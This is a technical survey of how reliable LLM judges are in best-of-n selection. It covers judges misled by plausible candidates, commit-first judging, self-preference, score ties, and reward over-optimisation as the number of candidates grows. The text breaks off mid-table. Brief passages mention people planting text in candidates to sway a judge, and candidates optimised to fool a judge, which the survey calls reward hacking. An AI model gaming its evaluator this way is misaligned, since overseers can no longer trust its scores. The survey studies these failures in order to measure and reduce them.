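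A judge can also pick up a false belief from the candidate. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, tested 16 small judges, none above 14 billion parameters. When one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, reasoned at length before its verdict, its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 85.5%. The errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer, because the judge followed the plausible steps to the end even though it had been given the correct answer. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes how people can also deliberately put text in a candidate to sway the judge.

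Sometimes a judge has the right information but gives a verdict that doesn't follow from it, even after listing the evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) asked judges to list the evidence for and against a claim and then give a verdict. On claims where the evidence conflicted, GPT-5.6 Terra gave 27 one-sided verdicts, and in 18 of those cases its own list included evidence for the other side. The same was true of 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 one-sided verdicts.

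### Making the judge answer first

If candidates mislead judges, one remedy is commit-first judging, in which the judge writes down its own answer before using the candidate and accepts the candidate only if the two answers match. Zhou tested this on wrong answers that the trained model had produced for grade-school math problems. A small judge, Qwen3-4B, accepted 71.9% of them when told to recompute the solution with the candidate in view, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to an answer first. The judge could solve 93% of these problems by itself, so its mistakes with the candidate in view came mostly from not using an ability it already had.

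Zhou derives a limit on the errors that remain. If the judge reaches its answer independently of the candidate, it accepts a wrong candidate only when it has made the same mistake. That cannot happen more often than the judge is wrong, so

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − the judge's solve rate.

The limit is 100% minus the judge's solve rate on the questions the generator gets wrong. Those questions are usually harder, so a judge that solves 93% of all questions might solve only 60% of them, which makes the limit 40% rather than 7%.

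An exact-match rule also means the system can only return the judge's own answer. If the judge commits to 21, it rejects every candidate with the answer 15. The candidates then help determine whether the system answers, but they cannot make it right more often than the judge is. Commit-first judging is more useful where the comparison is looser, as with code, because a candidate can be better than the judge's own solution.

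Committing to a solution first also requires a capable judge. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then compared how often a judge approved the program it selected with how often that program passed hidden tests. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the approval rate exceeded the pass rate by 38 percentage points, and committing first cut this gap to 23. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model judged its own programs, committing first widened the gap from 59 to 64 points, because most of the solutions it committed to were wrong.

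*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) examined this weakness in a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks in batches of eight, producing 96 candidates in total. Half of each solution's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, and the two best solutions seeded the next batch. This is a repeated form of best-of-n selection, so a mistake that scores well can spread from one batch to the next. Gozel counted the candidates that scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests. Separately, each judge tried to solve every task three times.

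| Task | Judge | Judge's own attempts solved | Wrong but high-scoring, ordinary judging | Wrong but high-scoring, commit-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Merging intervals | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Parsing durations | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 3 | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

The interval task is to write a program that joins intervals that touch or overlap. The winning program also joined intervals that do not touch, turning 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4. Under ordinary judging, Opus found the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and gave the program full marks for it. Opus's own attempts at the task contained variants of the same misconception. Haiku, the smaller and cheaper model, solved the task every time and was rarely fooled.

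On the duration task, which neither model solved, committing first made the results worse. Opus committed to a solution that accepted malformed input and scored 0.667 on the hidden tests. In one of the two runs, the candidates settled at the same 0.667 while their evaluation score was 0.99. In the other, they recovered to 0.958.

These results suggest testing a judge before relying on it, by having it solve a sample of the tasks and grading its solutions with checks it has never seen. Gozel's version of this test took 12 calls per judge and cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Haiku. Few teams seem to use the defence itself, commit-first judging. Gozel found it in none of 24 relevant default configurations from eight evaluation frameworks. Nine of the configurations have the judge work through the problem with the candidate already in view, the approach that failed in Zhou's experiment.

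The study is too small to show how well the test predicts judge failure. The judge could be fooled on only two of the four tasks, and Haiku's results come from single runs. Three attempts per task are also too few to measure ability well. If the two judges were equally good at the interval task and four of their six attempts succeeded, Haiku would still get three of the four successes by chance one time in five. Commit-first judging worked in both Opus runs on that task, although Opus had solved it only once in three tries. Because Opus commits to one solution per run, it could have judged all 96 candidates against a wrong one. Gozel declares a competing interest as the founder of a company that assesses automated evaluators.

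Some systems use a looser version of the idea. The judge in *GRACE* (2026), a project on Canadian law, must work through the statute and reach its own outcome before reading an answer's conclusion. It then scores the answer on four criteria instead of requiring a match. This scoring suits legal reasoning, where two sound answers can differ in wording. However, Zhou's limit does not apply, because the judge can still find reasons to give a high score without a match.

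### Which way judges err

Judges often err by accepting wrong answers. Laddha and colleagues examined the mistakes of their three best judges when each verdict was limited to 10 tokens. About 60–65% of the errors accepted a wrong answer, and the rest rejected a correct one. These judges could see the correct answer, so the split may differ in best-of-n selection.

A judge can accept wrong solutions at a much higher rate than it rejects correct ones, even when the numbers of the two errors are similar. Suppose a judge reviews 75 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones, and it rejects 4 of the correct ones and accepts 6 of the wrong ones. It has rejected about 5% of the correct solutions and accepted 24% of the wrong ones.

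Some judges instead reject correct answers more often than they accept incorrect ones. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official ones. It wrongly rejected an answer in 10.8% of all cases, partly because it marked down answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough, and wrongly accepted one in 0.9%. It therefore rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted about 3% of the incorrect ones.

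A judge's accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested judges on explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges rated 84–89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. An explanation that would have helped the person get the request allowed outranked one that wouldn't only 56–62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. One of the judges, Luna, reached 96% when asked whether changing exactly the facts named would reverse the decision. Part of the leniency therefore came from asking for a general opinion instead of a specific prediction.

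### When the judge and the generator are related

Many systems use the same model, or two models from one company, to write and to judge. The judge might then favour text because a related model wrote it, which researchers call self-preference. It might also share the generator's gaps in knowledge and miss the same mistakes in any text it judges.

Self-preference matters less in best-of-n selection than in comparisons between models. When one generator writes all the candidates, a judge that adds two points to that generator's text raises every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. The bonus can still push wrong candidates over a fixed threshold, and it can distort the choice when the candidates come from several generators. A blind spot shared by the judge and the generator harms selection in all of these cases.

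Early measurements did not separate a judge's preference for its own text from its false beliefs about the answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) gave judges a choice between their own wrong answer and another model's correct one. Models that were better at a task were more likely to choose their own wrong answer. But a judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, and it would then make the same choice even if it had no preference for its own text.

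Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations with a control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge preferred the replacement. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. Most of the apparent self-preference was poor judgment on questions the judge couldn't answer.

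The remainder was uneven. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% probability of being the better choice, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. That figure comes from only 50 questions. Reasoning before the verdict had reduced the bias in the 2025 experiments, but Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and some Qwen models became more biased.

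Some judges also favor models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference for any of three generators.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that judges favored answers from their own model family in all four open-weight families tested (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). They compared how much support different judges gave to the same family's answers, so that a family would not look biased just because its answers were good. Judges from the same family gave those answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did.

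Familiarity may explain part of this preference. Judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family, and accounting for that difference shrank the measured family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not treat this as proof that familiarity causes the preference. If it does, it could also affect a choice among candidates from a single generator, because the judge will find some of them more predictable than others.

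Switching to a judge from another company removes direct self-preference but may leave the blind spot in place. In Zhou's experiment, wrong answers written to satisfy a Qwen judge also passed Llama and Gemma judges more often than before. The control used by Roytburg and colleagues also suggests that the judge's ability to answer the question matters most. A designer choosing between two judges would therefore learn more from testing both on questions that the generator gets wrong than from checking which company made each judge.

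## When the judge's scores are miscalibrated or tied

A judge that makes no factual errors about a question can still cause a wrong selection, because selection depends only on its scores. A score is calibrated if it matches how often candidates with that score are correct. For example, 70% of the candidates that a calibrated judge scores at 0.7 are correct. Researchers use "miscalibrated" for several faults, some of which do not harm selection.

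### Three faults in a set of scores

The table shows four hypothetical candidates for one prompt. The calibrated scores give each candidate's real chance of being correct, and each of the other columns adds one fault to these scores.

| Candidate | Calibrated | Inflated | Bonus for length | Rounded to the nearest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
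| C | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Chance that top-score selection is right | 70% | 70% | 60% | 53% |

Inflation moves every score halfway towards 1. The candidates stay in the same order, so top-score selection still returns A, but a fixed threshold no longer works. Suppose accept-then-pick selection accepts any score above 0.5, which should mean the candidate is more likely right than wrong. With calibrated scores, it accepts A and B, and a random pick between them is right 65% of the time. With inflated scores, it accepts all four candidates, and a random pick is right only 42.5% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would fix this, and a designer can find the right threshold from a sample of candidates with known answers.

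The judge gives B an extra 0.2 for being the longest candidate, which ranks B above A. Moving the threshold or stretching or shifting the whole scale can't restore A to first place, because the correction has to treat B differently from the others.

Rounding gives A, B and C the same score of 0.5, so the system picks one of them at random and is right 53% of the time. With the unrounded scores, it would have picked A. If the judge reports only the rounded scores, they can't be used to distinguish A from C later.

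### Agreement across prompts and within one prompt

Teams often check a judge by calculating the correlation between its scores and a set of reference labels. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means that high scores go with high labels. The check can give a good result for a judge that picks the wrong candidate every time, as in this invented case:

| Prompt | Candidate | True quality | Judge's score |
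|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Easy | B | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Hard | C | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Hard | D | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The correlation across all four rows is 0.97 because the judge correctly scores answers to the easy prompt above answers to the hard one. But best-of-n selection only compares answers to the same prompt, A with B and C with D, and the judge scores the worse candidate higher in both pairs.

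To separate the two abilities, Landesberg splits each score into two parts:

score = average score for the prompt + the candidate's deviation from that average.

The reference labels also split into a prompt average and each candidate's deviation from it. All candidates for a prompt share the average, so only the deviations affect which one wins. The correlation between the judge's deviations and the labels' deviations measures how well the judge ranks candidates within a prompt. In the invented case, that correlation is −1.

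Landesberg applied this to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four candidates: two from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama-405B. The judge, GPT-5, scored each candidate separately on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 within prompts.

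The gap is possible because most of the variance came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Some prompts drew worse answers from every model, and the judge scored those answers lower. The rest of the variance came from differences between candidates for the same prompt.

### How much of the possible gain the judge recovers

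A low within-prompt correlation doesn't directly tell a designer how much better the selected answers are. Landesberg measures that with recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best candidates − quality of random picks).

Landesberg gives an example with four candidates of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick has an average quality of about 0.74, so a perfect judge would gain about 0.16. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system picks at random and recovery is zero. If the judge ties the best two for the top score, the average pick has a quality of 0.80 and recovery is 37%. A judge that confidently chooses the 0.70 candidate does worse than random, with a recovery of −27%. Over a whole test, the formula averages each of its three qualities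 across prompts, so prompts with large differences between candidates count for more.

In the main audit, GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 18.9% to 23.3%. It picked the best of the four candidates 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

Ties were part of the reason. GPT-5 could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. It gave both candidates the same score in 67% of pairs, and for 99% of prompts at least two candidates tied for the highest score. Asking a judge for a score out of 100 therefore doesn't guarantee fine-grained scores.

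A simplified model helps show how much the ties reduce recovery. Suppose quality and scores follow the same bell curve, centered on zero, and the correlation between them within a prompt is ρ. A candidate with score S then has an expected quality of ρS. Because the curves are the same, the highest score in the pool equals, on average, the highest quality. The winner's expected quality is therefore ρ times that of the best candidate, so recovery equals ρ for any number of candidates.

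With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, this model predicts 27% recovery, only six points above the actual figure. Removing the ties could raise recovery by more than six points, because ties also lower the correlation. But even without ties, a judge that ranks candidates this weakly would probably miss most of the possible gain.

Landesberg also simulated coarser scales while keeping the judge's underlying noise fixed. Recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. Since using 20 levels lowered recovery only slightly, the many ties in the audit probably came from GPT-5 giving similar candidates the same few scores.

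### How far the audit generalizes

The reference labels, numbers from 0 to 1 that came with the stored responses, are a weak point. Landesberg takes them as given. They probably come from *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which used 4,961 Arena prompts, five sets of responses and labels from GPT-5. If so, GPT-5 was both the judge and the reference, and the 21.0% measures how far two rounds of GPT-5 scoring disagreed. But one passage in Landesberg's appendix implies that the labels are human, so their origin is uncertain.

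A test with objective answers supports the main finding. On 512 mathematics prompts, where each candidate was either right or wrong, the correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts, and recovery was 30%. The gap between the two correlations was smaller because only 30% of the variance in correctness came from differences between prompts.

Landesberg also compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 Arena prompts:

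| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Pairs tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

Every judge agreed with the labels better overall than within prompts, but recovery varied widely. Oddly, GPT-5 did much worse in the main audit than GPT-4.1-mini did here. The 21.0% figure is good evidence that a judge can select poorly despite a respectable overall correlation, but it is a bad estimate of what a strong judge can do.

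The choice of candidates matters at least as much as the choice of judge. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt in the main audit, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the original four answers. Best-of-n selection usually draws its candidates from one generator, so they tend to be alike, and a test that includes obviously bad answers will overstate how well the judge can choose between them. In a pilot with four candidates from Llama-3.3-70B for each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini had an overall correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of 2.2%. The sample is too small for a reliable figure, but the pilot is the closest of these tests to ordinary best-of-n selection.

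### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration uses a small labelled sample to convert a judge's scores into better estimates of quality. A common method, isotonic regression, fits the labels with a curve that never falls as the score rises. Landesberg and Narayan use it to estimate the average quality of whole systems. When they calculated 95% confidence intervals from raw judge scores, the intervals missed the true average in all 50 repetitions. With recalibration and a correction for sampling error, about 95% of the intervals contained the true average.

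The same method has almost no effect on selection. A curve that always rises can't change which candidate has the highest score, and one with flat stretches can only add ties. When Landesberg recalibrated the five judges' scores this way, their overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

A recalibration that also uses answer length can reorder the candidates. It raised recovery by 2.6 points but lowered the agreement between the judges' pairwise preferences and the labels by 3.7 points. Length broke many ties but was not a good guide to quality. Landesberg and Narayan had found that adjusting for length helped in ranking whole systems, and they warn that judges often favor longer answers. In the main audit, however, Landesberg found no systematic effect of length on the judge's errors. A designer should therefore check that a judge has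 a bias before correcting for it.

A recalibration can also fail when the source of the candidates changes. Landesberg and Narayan fitted a recalibration to one model's answers. It worked for three other sets of responses, but for a model instructed to be unhelpful, it overestimated average quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. An acceptance threshold based on it would have let through far too many bad answers.

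### Comparing two candidates directly

Pairwise judging avoids many ties by asking which of two candidates is better. Landesberg tested it with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs whose candidates the model had also scored separately, and the share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. The separate scores had tied on 3,662 pairs where the labels favored one candidate. Direct comparison nearly always produced a choice for these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could detect many differences that its separate scores did not show.

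The benefit is much less certain with four candidates:

| Test | Judge | Recovery with separate scores | Recovery with direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of 4, some pairs compared, 3,741 prompts | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Best of 4, all pairs compared, 100 prompts | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Best of 4, all pairs compared, 40 prompts | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

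Of the 7,000 pairs, 500 compare an ordinary answer with a deliberately unhelpful one, which raises recovery for direct comparison. The larger best-of-4 test is exploratory because it reused these comparisons and because hardly any prompt had all six needed to fully rank four candidates. When Landesberg ran all six, direct comparison did worse than separate scores with both judges and used more than twice as many tokens.

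Landesberg concludes that the benefit depends on the judge and the task. The two complete tests are small. GPT-5's separate scores recovered 79.8% in one of them but about 21% in the much larger audit, and Landesberg doesn't explain the difference. Until someone does, comparing the two methods within a row is safer than comparing across rows.

### Finer, repeated and separate scores

Another way to avoid ties, used by Kwok and colleagues, is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge already computes for each, instead of keeping only the most likely score. Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 5, a judge gives candidate A a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and gives candidate B 60% and 40%. Both would normally score 5, but the weighted averages are 4.9 for A and 4.6 for B.

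Kwok and colleagues tested this and two other changes with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge. Each test pair contained one successful and one failed agent run on the same Terminal-Bench V2 task. The table shows how often the judge scored the successful run higher.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Using 20 possible scores instead of 1 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Scoring 16 times instead of once | 74.7% | 77.5% |
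| Combining three criteria instead of using the best one alone | 76.4% | 78.3% |

The three criteria were whether the run met the task's requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether its logs were free of errors. The gains overlap, so they can't be added. Repetition doesn't remove the judge's consistent errors, and Kwok and colleagues found that these errors reduced the benefit on harder examples.

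Fewer ties do not necessarily lead to better choices. Kwok and colleagues scored the two runs of the database task 100 times with each method. The last column of this table adds the success rate if a coin toss decided between tied runs.

| Scoring method | Correct run higher | Tie | Wrong run higher | Correct pick, with a coin toss for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56% |
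| Weighted average, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69% |
| Weighted average, 1 to 20 | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77% |

The finest-grained method improved selection from 56% to 77%, so the rise from 12 to 77 greatly overstates the gain. It also ranked the wrong run higher 23 times, which the coarse scores never did. When scores tie, the system can at least detect that the judge couldn't separate the candidates.

The same arithmetic accounts for the gain in another of their tests. Some companies do not let users see the probabilities a model assigns to each score, so Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of each pair and Gemini 2.5 Flash turn it into weighted scores. Accuracy rose to 80.1%, from 74.9% with GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. But GPT-5.5's scores had tied in 10.9% of pairs, and each tie counted as a failure. Settling those ties with a coin toss would have raised its accuracy to about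 80.4% without Gemini.

Landesberg found a similar pattern when averaging five scores for each candidate on 500 prompts. Ties for the highest score fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the two leading candidates, and only when their scores were close, reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 judge calls per prompt instead of 20.

The best test of these methods is the final choice among several candidates. Kwok and colleagues combined weighted scores, eight repetitions, three criteria and their tournament. On Terminal-Bench V2, with five runs per task by GPT-5.5, this raised success from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%, so the combination achieved 38% of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, with one patch from each of three models, success rose from the models' average of 76.1% to 78.2%, which was 25% of the possible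 gain, since a perfect judge would have reached 84.4%. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the three models, scored 76.8% alone, 1.4 points less than the three models with a judge.

### From pairs to pools

A judge's accuracy on pairs can overstate how well it will select from a larger pool. Suppose a judge gives a sound candidate 8 out of 10 and five flawed ones 7, 7, 7, 6 and 9. It ranks the sound candidate higher in four of the five pairs, an accuracy of 80%, but choosing the top score returns the flawed candidate that scored 9.

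*Time to REFLECT* measured this effect using records of AI research agents at work. The researchers used a language model to insert one fault, such as an invented citation or a repeated search, into a copy of each sound record or report. Two people checked every pair of original and altered copy. A judge passed only if it scored the original strictly higher.

Judges had difficulty even with single pairs. The best of 14 judges passed 45.7% of the tests for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for faults in tool use and 47.5% for faults in final reports. A tie counted as a failure, so a pass rate below 50% doesn't mean that a judge did worse than guessing. A small fault in a long record can easily leave the overall score unchanged.

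The further drop with four to seven flawed versions was largest for records of the agents' work, which are long, so a fault in any step can go unnoticed. A designer who plans to choose among eight candidates should therefore test the judge on pools of eight, preferably with the usual mix of good and bad candidates.

Judges did better when they scored a single step instead of a whole record. On reasoning faults, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. In these tests, however, the judges scored the step that contained the fault. In practice, the location of the fault is unknown, so a system would have to score every step of every candidate and combine the results, and it could make an error at each step.

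## When more candidates make the answer worse

Choosing the candidate that the judge scores highest can give a worse answer with fifty candidates than with five, even though the larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer. A candidate can get the highest score because it is good or because the judge overrates it. Whether a larger pool makes the chosen answer worse depends on which candidates the judge overrates and by how much.

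### The optimizer's curse

People who choose the option with the highest estimated value tend to get less than the estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* and illustrated it with three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is unbiased but contains a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is overrated by that much on average. With thirty options the figure is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about the paper.

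This example has disappointment but no loss of quality, since every option is worth the same. When the options differ in value, the disappointment shrinks and the choice starts to matter. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If neighboring values are one unit apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the chosen option is the best one 73% of the time. At three units apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time.

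Adding candidates can widen the gap between the winner's score and its true quality and still improve the answer. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus an error, and the two independently follow bell curves with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any candidate's score is then real quality and half is error. With three candidates, the winner's score averages 1.2 and its quality 0.6. With a thousand, they average 4.6 and 2.3, so the gap grows from 0.6 to 2.3 even though the answer is much better.

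Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a general version of this. If quality follows a bell curve and the error is independent of it and follows a bell curve too, then

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error),

with both averages set to zero. Expected quality always rises with the score, so errors of this kind can't make the answer worse as n grows. A decline needs errors that behave differently, and in particular errors that dominate among the highest scores.

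This can happen when the judge scores some candidates less reliably than others. Suppose the variance of quality in the formula is 1. Candidate A scores 2.0 with an error variance of 1, so its expected quality is 1.0. Candidate B scores 1.8 with an error variance of 0.25, so its expected quality is 1.44. Top-score selection returns A, even though B is the better choice. To correct for this, Smith and Winkler combine each estimate with a prior expectation in this way before choosing. When all the scores are equally reliable, this correction lowers the winner's estimate but doesn't change the choice.

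### One wrong answer that always wins

A simple thought experiment shows how accuracy can decline as candidates are added. Suppose a generator gives the correct answer on 30% of its tries, one particular wrong answer on 10%, and assorted wrong answers on the other 60%. The judge always ranks correct candidates above the assorted wrong ones, but it ranks the particular wrong answer above everything.

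Top-score selection returns the wrong answer that the judge scores highest whenever the pool contains it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^n. The user gets a correct answer only if the pool contains at least one correct candidate and no copy of that wrong answer, which has probability 0.9^n − 0.6^n.

| Candidates | Coverage | Top score: favored wrong answer | Top score: correct answer | Accept-then-pick: correct answer |
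|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 34% | 53% | 65% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 34% | 75% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 75% |

Success peaks at four candidates. From twelve candidates on, the system does worse than a single answer with no judge. The last column assumes that the same judge accepts the correct answers and the wrong answer it favors, and rejects everything else. Accept-then-pick selection levels off at its precision ceiling of 75%, because the wrong answer gets no advantage from its higher score.

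This judge would do well on an ordinary test on pairs. Given one correct and one wrong candidate, it ranks the correct one higher six times out of seven (86%). Its one serious error is at the top of the ranking, so top-score selection picks that wrong answer more often as the number of candidates grows. In Gozel's experiment, Claude Opus gave full marks to a wrong answer of this type, a faulty interval program.

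### Early evidence of over-optimisation

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported such a decline in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was right, and trained a judge to predict the label. With 6-billion-parameter models, choosing the top-scoring solution gave better results as the pool grew to 400 candidates, then worse results beyond that. They attributed the decline to a wide enough search finding wrong solutions that the judge scores highly. In most of their tests they used 100 candidates, which was enough to get most of the benefit.

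Cobbe and colleagues also found that a small judge worked well with a large generator, which led them to suspect that judges often relied on fairly coarse cues. This may explain why the judge was easy to fool, since such cues can separate typical right solutions from typical wrong ones and still fail on the oddest of several hundred.

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in much more detail. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters define true quality. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and used these as judges. The average gain in true quality over an unselected answer, R, followed the curve

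R = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far selection shifts the returned answers from the generator's usual output. For best-of-n selection, d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n). The coefficients α and β depend on the judge. α sets the early gain, and β determines how quickly the judge's errors reduce it. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β).

Since d depends on the logarithm of n, the decline can be very slow. Going from 1,000 candidates to 60,000 raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2. For a hypothetical judge with α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at about 147 candidates, and two-thirds of the peak gain remains at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using pools of up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results well for pools of up to 60,000.

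Larger judges and more training data gave better true quality, though judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same d. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of data size. Their "true" quality is also a score from one model, so the experiment measures how a small judge departs from a large one rather than from people.

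A decline can begin with far fewer candidates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The judge predicts where each candidate movement would lead and scores it for safety and progress. In one example, as the pool grew from 5 candidates to 50, the judge's scores for the winning movements kept rising, while an accurate simulator's scores for the same movements fell.

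### Four possible curves

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways true quality can change as n grows. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall (which they call "reward hacking"), fall and then rise ("reward grokking"), or fall from the start.

Their analysis replaces each score with its percentile u among all the candidates the generator might write, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The winner of a pool of n has a percentile with probability density n·u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. If r(u) is the average true quality of candidates at percentile u, the winner's expected quality is

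f(n) = ∫ r(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, from u = 0 to 1.

The paper's main theorem sets two conditions on the selection method. A larger n must make any higher percentile more likely relative to any lower one, and the rate at which the log density changes with n must be continuous and increase with the percentile u. For best-of-n selection this rate is 1/n + ln u, which increases with u. Khalaf and colleagues conclude that if true quality is bounded and never negative, f(n) either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point.

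That conclusion is too broad. Suppose the top 0.1% of candidates by the judge's score are all correct, the next 9.9% are all wrong, the next 40% are all correct and the bottom half are all wrong. This case meets the theorem's conditions, but the success rate of top-score selection rises from 40% with one candidate to 61% with three, falls to 5% with 45 and rises again to 63% with 1,000, so the curve has two turning points. For best-of-n selection, a single turning point is certain only if r(u) changes direction no more than once, as it does in the thought experiment.

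Khalaf and colleagues use the turning point to choose n, with a method they call HedgeTune. A designer collects a sample of candidates with both the judge's scores and true scores, converts the judge's scores to percentiles, and finds the n at which the slope of f(n) is zero:

∫ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

In the thought experiment, the solution is 3.9, which rounds to four, the correct best value. If the curve might turn more than once, the equation can have several solutions, so a designer should also plot success up to the largest n under consideration.

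HedgeTune can also adjust a softer selection rule, which picks a candidate at random but favors those with higher scores. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with an artificial judge that was accurate except among its top 5% of scores, where higher scores went with lower quality. With about 50 or more candidates, the tuned soft rule achieved around 10% higher true quality than top-score selection. They then trained small reward models to imitate a larger one. In runs where quality rose and then fell, tuning kept it at its peak. In runs where higher scores consistently went with lower quality, the best setting ignored the judge.

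The method needs true scores for its calibration sample. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge could supply them, but that judge's errors would then affect the choice of n. A single n chosen for a whole set of prompts will also be too high for some and too low for others.

### Averages decide early, extremes decide late

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain which of the four curves to expect for questions with right and wrong answers. Top-score selection succeeds when the best-scoring correct candidate beats the best-scoring wrong one. In a small pool, this depends mostly on the average score of each group, but in a large pool it depends on each group's upper tail, the small share of unusually high scores.

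The first step is easy to calculate. If q is the probability that a correct candidate outscores a wrong one, going from one candidate to two changes the success rate by

p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

Two candidates are therefore better than one exactly when the judge ranks more than half of such pairs correctly.

If both groups' scores follow bell curves, their averages and spreads determine the curve:

| Curve as n grows | Higher average score | Wider spread of scores |
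|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Correct candidates | Correct candidates, or equal |
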